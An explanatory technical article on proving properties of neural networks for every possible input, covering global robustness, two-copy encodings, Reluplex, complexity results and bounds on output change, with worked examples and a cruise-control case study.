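# Proving Neural Network Properties for All Possible Inputs: Results and Limits

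## What does it mean to prove something about a network for every possible input?

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to settle by mathematical proof whether a trained neural network has a stated property. The usual alternative is testing, which means running the network on many example inputs and checking the outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) explain in their survey of the field, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, that testing cannot cover every possible input because there are effectively infinitely many, so a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on other inputs.

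A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but most published proofs cover only small regions around known inputs, such as the pictures in a test set. Fewer attempt to cover every input a network could receive. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) pointed to two such successes, one on robustness and one on fairness, and argued that strong guarantees for all potential inputs are feasible. Whether they are right depends on what such a proof states and how a computer finds one.

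### The network and the verifier

A feed-forward network is a function computed in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes each sum through an activation function. The verification literature mostly studies the ReLU, max(0, x), which is either active (it outputs x) or inactive (it outputs 0). The rest of the network is linear, so the difficulty of verification comes from the ReLUs.

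*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses an example network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One ReLU computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), another computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output is their sum. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the ReLUs give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The first ReLU's input is never negative, and the second ReLU is active only when x₁ is larger than x₂. In both cases, the output equals x₁ plus the larger of the two inputs, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

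The square of allowed inputs is this network's input domain, the set of inputs that a proof covers. An input domain is usually a box that gives each input value a lower and an upper limit. For a greyscale image, the box might let every pixel vary between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the typical property as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The verifier tries to find a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition, or to show that none exists.

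In practice, the verifier receives one file with the network and another with a query that describes a counterexample to the property. To prove that the small network's output never exceeds 2.2, a user asks for an input in the square whose output is above 2.2. Under the query standard in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the verifier either reports that the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the property, or returns an input that satisfies the query, which refutes the property.

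Real verifiers may also run out of time or answer "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property is true. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound.

Verifying a property means determining whether it holds, so a counterexample is as much a result as a proof. The field's annual competition scores the two equally. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce its counterexample, and the organisers ran that input through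 the network. Anyone can quickly repeat this check, but most proofs are harder to check.

### From neighbourhoods to the whole domain

Verifiers most often check local robustness. A network is locally robust at a chosen input, such as a photograph it labels correctly, if every input within a small distance δ of it gets the same class. A local property like this one covers only the inputs near a chosen input, while a global property covers every input, or every relevant pair of inputs, in the input domain.

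Researchers usually prove local properties because people mostly care about the inputs a network will receive in use, and nobody has a precise definition of those. As Cordeiro and colleagues explain, the common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a toy classifier to show how much such a collection can miss. The classifier has a single input and five training examples: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to one class, 0.7 and 1 to the other. Standard software learns a rule that classifies all five correctly and switches class at about 0.6946. The classifier is locally robust within a radius of 0.005 around each example, but these neighbourhoods cover only 4% of the range from 0 to 1. The switching point lies just outside the neighbourhood of 0.7, which starts at 0.695. An arbitrarily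 small change to the input there can change the class, and none of the five certificates covers that point.

Checking more neighbourhoods does little to cover the input space when a network has many inputs. If each input has a range of length 1, covering it with regions 0.1 wide takes 10 regions for one input, 100,000 for five, and 10 to the power 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, add that a verifier takes noticeable time to check each neighbourhood, and that robustness in any set of neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in unexamined ones.

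### Properties that compare runs

Some global properties concern one run of the network at a time, so a single violating input refutes them. One example is that the output never exceeds 2.2. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) gives another, that the classifier's confidence (the highest class probability it assigns) stays above some threshold for every input.

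A counterexample to robustness over the whole domain is a pair of inputs rather than a single input. Suppose the small network must produce outputs at most 0.15 apart for any two inputs that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. It outputs 1 on (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't show a violation by itself. But it outputs 1.2 on (0.6, 0.6), so the two inputs together violate the requirement because their outputs are 0.2 apart. Boetius and Leue point out that in local robustness, the chosen input supplies a fixed class to compare against. A global property has no such reference point.

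A hyperproperty is a property that compares several runs of the same network on different inputs. Most of the global properties that people want are hyperproperties. Monotonicity, which can mean that raising one input never lowers the output, compares two runs. So does a limit on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over the input domain. Dependency fairness, Boetius and Leue's term for the requirement that changing only a sensitive attribute never changes the predicted class, compares one run for each value of the attribute. Some verification researchers call the same property causal fairness, although it involves no causal model.

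Most verifiers are designed to check properties of a single run. The standard way to check a property of pairs of inputs is the two-copy encoding, also called self-composition, which turns it into a property of one larger network made of two copies placed side by side. In Boetius and Leue's version, a small generator network takes an input x and a shift whose coordinates each lie between −δ and δ. It outputs x and x plus the shift, moving the latter back to the edge of the box of allowed inputs if it falls outside. Each of these two inputs goes into its own copy of the network under study. A small checker network then takes both outputs and computes ε minus the gap between them, where ε is the largest gap allowed. The requirement on pairs holds exactly when the checker's output is never negative.

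People write the generator and the checker down exactly instead of training them, using identities such as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so a verifier can already handle every part of the construction. The network outputs x₁ plus the larger input. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.15, the input (0.5, 0.5) and a shift of 0.1 in both coordinates make the checker output −0.05, which refutes the requirement. With ε = 0.2, the checker's output never goes below zero, because each of the network's two terms can change by at most 0.1.

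The encoding doubles the number of ReLUs. For years it was also awkward to write, because the first version of the query standard allowed only one network with one input, so users had to merge the copies into one file first. In the version by Roy and colleagues, a query can declare the same network twice and mark the copies as equal, so a verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other.

### Why "nearby inputs, same class" cannot hold

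Local robustness can't be made global simply by requiring it at every input. That would mean any two inputs at most δ apart must get the same class, and no useful classifier on a box can satisfy this, however small δ is.

If two inputs in the box always get the same class when they are at most δ apart, then the classifier gives one class to the whole box. The straight line between any two inputs a and b in the box stays inside the box, so we can choose a sequence of points along it, from a to b, with each point at most δ from the next. Each point has the same class as the next, so a and b have the same class.

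The chain can be short. If distance means the largest change in any single pixel, two images with pixels between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart, so a chain with δ = 0.01 needs at most 100 steps, whatever the size of the image. The same conclusion holds for a domain of any shape, provided it is connected. The inputs that share a's class would have to be more than δ away from all the others, and a connected domain cannot be split into two parts with a gap between them. A domain made of separate pieces, for example because one input is a category with no values in between, can have a different class on each piece.

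The same reasoning shows that finitely many certified neighbourhoods cannot cover the whole box if the classifier uses more than one class. If they did, they would link up by touching or overlapping, those that met would share a class, and the classifier would assign a single class to the whole box. They therefore leave a gap along the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts at robustness certification are futile. That goes further than the proof supports, because a certificate for one neighbourhood remains true of that neighbourhood even though such certificates cannot be extended to all inputs.

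Researchers have revised the requirement in three ways. The first replaces the condition on classes with one on outputs, so that any two inputs at most δ apart must give outputs at most ε apart. The small network above satisfies this (δ, ε) form of global robustness with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. This form suits controllers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, whose commands should not jump when the surroundings barely change. It suits classifiers less well, because a very small change in the scores can still change the class, an objection that Izza and Marques-Silva raise.

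Another repair keeps the classes but exempts inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, since those tend to lie near the decision boundary. For the remaining repair, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra class that means "not robust here" and requires only that nearby inputs never get different ordinary classes. They note that a network could satisfy this by giving every input the extra class, so a proof of the property means little without a figure for how often the network gives a correct ordinary answer.

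### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

Verifiers usually rely on over-approximation, which replaces the exact set of values a network can reach with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If every value in the larger set is acceptable, so is every value the network can produce, and the proof is sound.

For an input z between −1 and 1, the graph of a ReLU is flat at 0 up to z = 0 and then rises in a straight line to 1. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the standard replacement, which bounds this graph with two straight lines. The upper line, (z + 1)/2, joins the ends of the graph, and the lower line runs beneath it. The verifier allows any output between the lines. At z = 0, this relaxed version therefore allows outputs up to 0.5, although the ReLU's true output is 0.

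That slack is enough to make a proof about the small network fail. Its second ReLU receives x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. Replacing that ReLU with the upper line gives an upper bound on the output of 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which reaches 2.5 at the input (1, 1). The verifier therefore cannot confirm that the output stays below 2.2, and it reports (1, 1) as a suspected counterexample. This is a false alarm, because the actual network outputs 2 at (1, 1). Athavale and colleagues use a looser over-approximation that encloses the values in a zonotope, a kind of many-sided symmetric shape, and obtain a range from 0 to 3 for the same network.

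Branch and bound removes false alarms by splitting the problem into smaller cases. Here one split is enough. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU is active and the output is exactly 2x₁. If x₁ is at most x₂, the ReLU is inactive and the output is exactly x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, which proves the property for every point in the square. On a larger network, the verifier computes bounds for each case, drops the case if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it on another ReLU. It stops when it has proved every case or confirmed a counterexample. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports that most modern verifiers work this way. Some verifiers split the input box instead, at least on small problems.

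Splitting ReLUs also restores completeness. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once the verifier has fixed each one as active or inactive, it no longer has to approximate anything. However, the number of cases can double with every ReLU whose state is undetermined.

Pairs of inputs add a difficulty because over-approximating the two copies separately loses the connection between them. Athavale and colleagues show this by feeding the same input to both copies of the small network. The true difference between the outputs is zero, but subtracting one over-approximation from the other gives a range from −1 to 1. Methods that track the difference layer by layer find that it is zero. Fukuda and colleagues also split the analysis into cases by which copy has the larger value at a given neuron. This sharpens the bounds, but their verifier remains incomplete because knowing which value is larger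 before a ReLU only limits the difference afterward to between zero and its previous value.

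## Why did such proofs look out of reach in 2017?

The earliest algorithmic proof about a neural network already covered its whole input domain. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) studied a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis. It has six inputs, one for each joint angle, and a single hidden layer of three neurons. These neurons use the logistic function, a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, instead of the ReLU. The hand was within 0.35 metres of the centre in all 141 training examples, and Pulina and Tacchella asked whether the network's prediction could ever leave that range.

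Their tool encloses the curve in a row of boxes and passes this over-approximation to a solver. When the solver reports a violation, the tool runs the real network on the suspected counterexample. If it was a false alarm, the tool narrows the boxes and tries again. It found inputs that push the prediction beyond the intended limit of 0.35 metres, and others that push it beyond 0.55. It also proved, in about six seconds, that no input pushes the prediction beyond 0.575, a limit 64% wider than intended.

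Narrower boxes made proofs much slower, even with three hidden neurons. To prove an easier limit of 0.65 metres, the solver took 0.13 seconds with boxes 0.5 wide, 30 seconds with boxes 0.05 wide, and 27 hours with boxes 0.005 wide. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, reports that these early methods could handle at most tens of activation functions.

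The property was also modest. A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, pointed out that anyone who needs outputs in a certain range can clip values outside it. Clipping doesn't ensure robustness, since an output confined to a range can still jump from one end to the other when the input barely changes.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

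A verifier that splits on every ReLU must check up to 2ⁿ cases for a network with n ReLUs, or about 10⁹⁰ when n is 300. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, can solve any one case quickly, but there are too many cases to check them all.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method so that it rarely has to choose whether a ReLU is active or inactive. The algorithm treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one by one, the way simplex corrects violated linear constraints.

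They illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two ReLUs, which receive x and −x. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs, so for inputs between 0 and 1 it equals the input. The query asks for an input in that range with an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. The output must equal the sum of the ReLUs, so the algorithm raises the first ReLU's outgoing value to 0.5. That ReLU now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which is impossible, so the algorithm raises its incoming value to 0.5 too. The network's input must then be 0.5, and the second ReLU receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every constraint now holds, so the algorithm has found an answer without splitting on either ReLU.

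Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. As it runs, it tightens the lower and upper limits on each variable. If the limits keep a ReLU's input positive, Reluplex fixes that ReLU as active, and if they keep it negative, as inactive. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the rest.

The test networks came from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues also proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. The longest chain of nested splits in these proofs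 averaged about 22, compared with 300 ReLUs in each network. However, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle have made a proof wrong.

In one of the failures, Reluplex timed out before it could determine whether one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically. Katz and colleagues attributed this to the large input domain and to that particular network.

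### Two copies and a wide domain

In a companion paper, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the same team set out the (δ, ε) form of global robustness for classifiers, where ε limits how much any class's score can change. One advantage they saw over local robustness is that a single query can cover the entire input space, so users don't have to pick test points and a suitable δ for each.

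But global robustness was much harder to check. The main reason they gave is that few ReLUs are always active or always inactive over a wide domain. In the small network from the previous section, the second ReLU receives x₁ − x₂. Within 0.1 of the input (0.8, 0.3), that difference stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so the ReLU is always active and the verifier doesn't need to split it into cases. Over the whole square, the difference runs from −1 to 1, so the verifier has to consider both cases.

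The other reason is that the two-copy encoding doubles the number of ReLUs. Over the whole square, the second ReLU is undetermined in both copies, which gives four combinations, compared with one in the local query. For an ACAS Xu network, the encoding has 600 ReLUs, and the worst-case number of cases is the square of the number for a single copy.

Katz and colleagues reported that Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. They judged the methods of the time insufficient for global robustness and suggested concentrating on a hybrid property, which requires every score to stay within ε of its value at a fixed input throughout the neighbourhood of radius δ around that input. Checking this property needs only one copy of the network and keeps the domain small.

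Even the hybrid could be slow. Katz and colleagues tested it at five inputs of one ACAS Xu network with δ = 0.018. At four of the inputs, every check finished within 25 minutes on one machine. At the fifth, Reluplex found a violation for ε = 0.01 in five seconds but took more than ten hours to prove the property for ε = 0.03. The hybrid also lacks what made the global definition attractive, because someone again has to choose which inputs to test. They left that as an open problem.

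### What NP-completeness says

The Reluplex paper also proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

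The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, already known to be NP-complete, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions of the form "a is true" or "a is false". The puzzle is to choose truth values that satisfy at least one condition in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

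This is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the formula has a solution. A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that quickly answered every query about every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This result concerns the worst case over all possible networks, so a particular network, or even most trained networks, may still be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues draw a comparison with logic problems like 3-SAT, which solvers often handle well in practice despite the same worst case. Their own short chains of splits fit that comparison.

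NP-completeness also doesn't explain why global robustness was so much harder than local robustness in 2017. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proved that for ReLU networks both are co-NP-complete when distance means the largest change in any coordinate. Co-NP contains the problems where a "no" answer is quick to check given the right evidence, which here is a counterexample. Checking global robustness doubles the size of the network, which doesn't change the complexity class but can make a verifier much slower if each additional ReLU may double its work. So the obstacle in 2017 was the running time of the available methods, and better methods could reduce it without contradicting any theorem.

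Verification can still be hard for networks with few inputs and narrow layers, though. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved that it remains NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each layer. The networks in their proof are deep and simulate a computer program step by step, with the program's data stored in the digits of the inputs. A network trained on ordinary data is unlikely to look like that.

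### Which properties are harder than robustness?

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classified several other properties that people want to hold for every input and found that many are no harder than robustness in this worst-case sense. For ReLU networks, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness are both co-NP-complete, just like robustness. Counterfactual fairness here is the same requirement as causal fairness for an attribute with two values. Non-interference, the requirement that a secret part of the input never affects the output, is in the same class.

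These properties all have the form "for every pair of inputs, something linear holds". To refute one, it is enough to give a violated condition and, for each copy of the network, an activation pattern (the list of active ReLUs). All the constraints are then linear, so a standard algorithm can quickly confirm that a violating pair exists.

To show that checking monotonicity is also as hard as anything in co-NP, Wurm again starts from a 3-SAT formula. He builds a network g whose output lies between 0 and 1, is 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution, and reaches 1 somewhere if it has one. He adds an input t between 0 and 1 and computes max(0, g(z) − t), where z stands for the other inputs. If g is always 0, the new output is too, so it never falls as t rises. If g(z) is positive for some z, the output falls from g(z) to 0 as t rises from 0 to g(z). The network is therefore monotone in t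 exactly when the formula has no solution.

Wurm is right that the same solvers can check monotonicity and certify robustness, once someone has written the two-copy encoding. But Wurm's conclusion that the two tasks are equally hard holds only for their complexity class. Local and global robustness also share a complexity class, yet in 2017 checking local robustness was feasible for networks about ten times as large as those for which checking global robustness was feasible.

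Wurm also discusses whether the hard cases depend on carefully chosen weights. He cites a 2026 result by Mojtaba Soltanalian that adding random noise to every weight does not make exact verification easy on average, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

Sigmoid networks are harder because the sigmoid curve is defined with the exponential function and has no straight pieces, so fixing which neurons are active and inactive no longer makes the problem linear. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that may use sigmoids and related smooth activations alongside ReLUs. It proves that an algorithm can settle every exact query about such networks only if some algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The logician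 Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the answer is still unknown. It is therefore also unknown whether a complete verifier for these networks can exist. *Verisig* (2018) shows that such queries about sigmoid networks are decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. It also shows that they are decidable under mild assumptions if the network has only one hidden layer.

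Most of this difficulty comes from demanding an exact answer. If the verifier is allowed to be wrong about cases within a small fixed tolerance of the limit, the problem is NP-complete again. Bournez and colleagues proved this even for sigmoid networks with six neurons per layer.

Some questions are harder even for ReLU networks, because they alternate between "there is" and "for every". One example is whether a network has a backdoor, a small patch of pixels that makes the network assign a certain class to every image containing it. A verifier can test one candidate patch, but ten pixels with 256 possible values each allow about 10^24 patches. Wurm proved that the problem is complete for the next level of difficulty above NP and co-NP. No method can always solve it with polynomially many robustness queries unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal.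 Whether every input has a small change that flips its class is a question of the same form, but Wurm leaves open whether it is equally hard.

Verification becomes hard in a different way when the network's weights can vary, for example because of memory faults or imprecise analogue hardware. With fixed weights, a network without ReLUs is linear and easy to verify. If the weights are uncertain, unknown weights in one layer multiply values that depend on unknown weights in earlier layers, so the constraints become polynomial. Wurm proved that deciding whether a permitted fault can cause a forbidden output is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. This holds even without ReLUs and for very small tolerances, although the proof requires networks that use some weights in two places, as convolutional image networks do.

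## How can the change in a network's output be bounded over its whole input domain?

In 2017, Reluplex could check global robustness only for networks with a few dozen nodes, and each run only determined whether changing every input value by at most a chosen δ kept the change in output within a chosen ε. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) instead looked for the smallest ε for a given δ. They accepted a value somewhat above the true minimum if a computer could find it quickly, since such a bound is still sound, only less precise.

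### Tracking the difference at every neuron

The exact ε is the solution of a maximisation problem over two copies of the network F:

maximise |F(x′) − F(x)|, where x and x′ lie in the input domain and differ by at most δ in every coordinate.

An optimiser can treat this as a mixed-integer linear program, in which every constraint is linear but some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU needs one such variable to record whether it is active. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

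Replacing each ReLU with bounding lines removes the 0–1 variables and leaves a linear program that is much quicker to solve. In the plain two-copy encoding, though, the resulting bounds are very loose, because relaxing the copies separately loses the connection between their hidden neurons.

Wang and colleagues therefore add two variables for every hidden neuron, one for the difference between the copies before the ReLU and one for the difference after it. The "interleaving" in the title refers to these links between the copies.

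The linear part of a layer is easy to handle because differences pass through the same weights as the values, and the biases cancel out. For a ReLU, d is the difference before it and r is the difference after it. If the neuron is active in both copies, r equals d; if it is inactive in both, r is 0; and if it is active in only one, r is between 0 and d. So r always lies between 0 and d, wherever in the domain the two inputs are.

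A linear program can't use this rule as it stands, because the permitted pairs of d and r form two triangles, one for positive d and one for negative d, that touch only at zero. The method encloses both triangles in a parallelogram. If d can range from l (negative) to u (positive), then

l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ r ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

With l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, the constraint keeps r within 0.075 of d/2. The approximation is worst at d = 0, where the two copies have equal values before the ReLU and so must have equal values after it, but the relaxation lets them differ by up to 0.075. This slack depends only on how far apart the two copies can be, whereas relaxing each copy separately creates slack that depends on the neuron's whole range over the domain, which is usually much larger.

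Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) had earlier followed differences through a network in *ReluDiff*, to compare the network with a compressed version of itself on the same input. They tested verifiers on proving that two identical networks always give almost the same output. One established verifier, DeepPoly, could not prove this however long it ran, and another, ReluVal, timed out after several hours. Their own tool took less than a second.

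### A worked example

Wang and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a network that has two inputs between −1 and 1. One hidden ReLU receives a = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and another receives b = x₂ − 0.5x₁. The output is max(0, max(0, a) − max(0, b)). With δ = 0.1, the exact range of the output change is −0.2 to 0.2. Moving from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.5) reaches the upper end of this range, raising the output from 0.9 to 1.1.

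With the plain two-copy encoding, a verifier that works through the network one layer at a time finds that each hidden ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1.5, and therefore that the network's output in each copy does too. These ranges don't capture how the two copies are related, so the best bound they give on the change is ±1.5, which is 7.5 times too wide. Relaxing all the ReLUs at once gives a range from −2.85 to 1.5 for the change. This is looser than necessary, because the same calculation puts each output between 0 and 1.44, so the two outputs can differ by at most 1.44.

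The same two techniques overestimate the output only slightly in a local problem. For inputs within 0.1 of (0, 0), the output is at most 0.125, and the techniques give upper bounds of 0.15 and 0.144.

With the interleaved encoding, the layer-by-layer calculation starts from the changes in a and b, each of which is at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so each hidden output also changes by at most 0.15. The difference between the hidden outputs therefore changes by at most 0.3, which gives a bound of ±0.3.

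Relaxation with the interleaved encoding gives a bound of ±0.275. By the formula above, each hidden ReLU's change is within 0.075 of half the change it receives, so the value going into the last ReLU can rise by at most half the rise in a − b, plus 0.15. Since a − b equals 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, it can rise by at most 0.2, which limits the rise in the last ReLU's input to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.25. With the range of ±0.3 from the layer-by-layer calculation, the last ReLU's output can then rise by at most 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.275. This improves on 0.3 because the relaxation accounts for a and b depending on the same two inputs, which prevents them from both moving by 0.15 in the directions that would change the output most.

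### Smaller problems and selective refinement

For larger networks, the method also splits the optimisation problem into smaller ones. It bounds each neuron using only a window of the last few layers before it, and takes the ranges and differences at the start of that window as given. It works from the input towards the output, so it has already computed them. The windows covered two layers in the small test networks and three in the large ones.

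Splitting the network into windows loses information about which neurons move together. At the start of each window, the method has only a bound on how far each neuron can move. This is why the layer-by-layer calculation in the worked example gives 0.3 when the true limit is 0.2.

To recover some precision, the method refines a limited number of ReLUs in each problem, representing them exactly with 0–1 variables. It picks those with the largest gap between the upper and lower lines of their relaxation. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues refined half the neurons in the small networks and 30 per layer in the large ones. The number of optimisation problems grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and the time to solve each one grows exponentially only with the number of refined neurons.

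### How tight are the bounds?

The small test networks predict a car's fuel consumption, with δ = 0.001. The large ones classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with δ = 2/255, or about 0.008 on a scale from black to white. All experiments ran on a computer with four processor cores.

The comparison includes two exact methods, Reluplex and the mixed-integer program. Where neither finished, Wang and colleagues attacked the network by starting from each example in the dataset and searching for a small input change that moves the output as far as possible. The largest output change they found is a lower limit on the true ε. For the digit networks, they list two of the ten class scores.

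| Task | Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Mixed-integer program | New method | Exact ε | Found by attack | Proved ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | – | 0.0657 |
| Fuel | 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | – | 0.0722 |
| Fuel | 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | – | 0.0653 |
| Fuel | 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | – | 0.0673 |
| Fuel | 64 | over 24 h | over 24 h | 50 s | unknown | 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
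| Digits | 1,416 | – | – | 4.8 h | unknown | 0.347 and 0.300 | 0.578 and 0.572 |
| Digits | 3,872 | – | – | 3.3 h | unknown | 0.453 and 0.420 | 0.874 and 0.723 |
| Digits | 5,824 | – | – | 3.5 h | unknown | 0.519 and 0.407 | 1.521 and 1.175 |

Where the exact value is known, the proved ε is 13% to 40% larger. At 64 neurons, neither exact method finished within 24 hours, while the new method took 50 seconds. The new method also ran on a network about 90 times as large.

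For the digit networks, the largest possible change is between the values in the last two columns. In the largest network, this means the maximum change in the first score is between 0.519 and 1.521. The proved figure is less than twice the attack's figure for the two smaller digit networks but almost three times as large for this one, which has the most layers. Some of that gap may exist because the attack started only from images in the dataset, whereas the proof also covers pairs of images that look like noise, where the output may change more.

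These networks have 1,472 to 7,176 hidden neurons according to the paper's text, but 1,416 to 5,824 according to its table. The table is probably right, because a follow-up by the same group repeats its figures for the same networks.

Exact methods are also no longer limited to 64 neurons. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also encode two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, but they check a property of its confident answers. By adding constraints that link the copies, they found nearly exact answers for several kinds of image change on a digit-recognition network with 2,077 neurons, some within five minutes. They could not compare their verifier directly with the interleaving method because that method's code was not available.

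### What a bound on scores means for the predicted class

A classifier's users care more about its answer than its scores. Suppose the 5,824-neuron network prefers the first of the two listed classes to the second. A change of at most 2/255 per pixel can lower the first score by at most 1.521 and raise the second by at most 1.175, so the gap between them can shrink by at most 2.696. If the gap was larger than that, the second class can't overtake the first. For a smaller gap, the bounds don't show whether it can.

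The number of images that pass this test depends on the scale of the scores, which varies widely between networks and which Wang and colleagues do not report. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested four networks that classify digits, and the largest lead a class could have over its closest rival ranged from 3.3 to 147. A required lead of 2.696 would exclude almost every image on the network with a maximum of 3.3, but could be easy to meet on the one with a maximum of 147. An image also has to pass the test against all nine rival classes.

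Adding the two bounds is pessimistic, because the pair of images that lowers one score the most may not be the pair that raises the other the most. A verifier could instead treat the gap between the scores as the network's output and bound its change directly. This would usually give a smaller bound, but the same bound would still apply to the whole domain, and only images with a larger gap would be proven safe.

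### A cruise-control system

A bound on output change is more directly useful for a network that estimates a quantity. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that follows another car and uses a camera to judge the distance. A five-layer network, trained on 100,000 images of 24 by 48 pixels, estimates the distance from each image. A controller then sets the acceleration based on this estimate and the car's own speed. The system counts as safe while the distance stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and the speed between 0.1 and 0.7, in the simulation's units.

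From the equations of motion, they calculated that the car always stays safe if the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. They then split the estimation error into the network's error on a clean image and the additional error when someone alters each pixel by up to 2/255. The interleaving method bounds the additional error at 0.0568 for every image whose pixels each stay within their own lower and upper limits. For the error on clean images, they used 0.0730. The sum is 0.1298, which is below 0.14, so they conclude that the system is safe.

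The 0.0568 comes from a proof about every image in the box, but 0.0730 is only the largest error on the images in a dataset, and a new image could have a larger one. If the network's distance error on even one clean image exceeded 0.0832, which is 14% above the worst error in the dataset, the total could exceed 0.14 and the argument would no longer apply. The bounds on how far the equations of motion deviate from the simulator are also empirical, since they come from simulation runs. So the network's resistance to small pixel changes is proved for all images, but the safety of the car is not.

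A proof about clean images would need a precise description of which pictures the camera can take and of the correct distance for each. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) write that worst-case limits on such errors may be impossible to obtain without strong and often unrealistic assumptions. They instead estimate the limits from recorded runs, and their guarantee holds with a chosen probability for new runs of the same kind.

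The simulation results were consistent with the calculation. In more than 1,000 minutes of driving with pixel changes of up to 2/255, the distance error never exceeded 0.14. With changes of up to 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

### Splitting on differences

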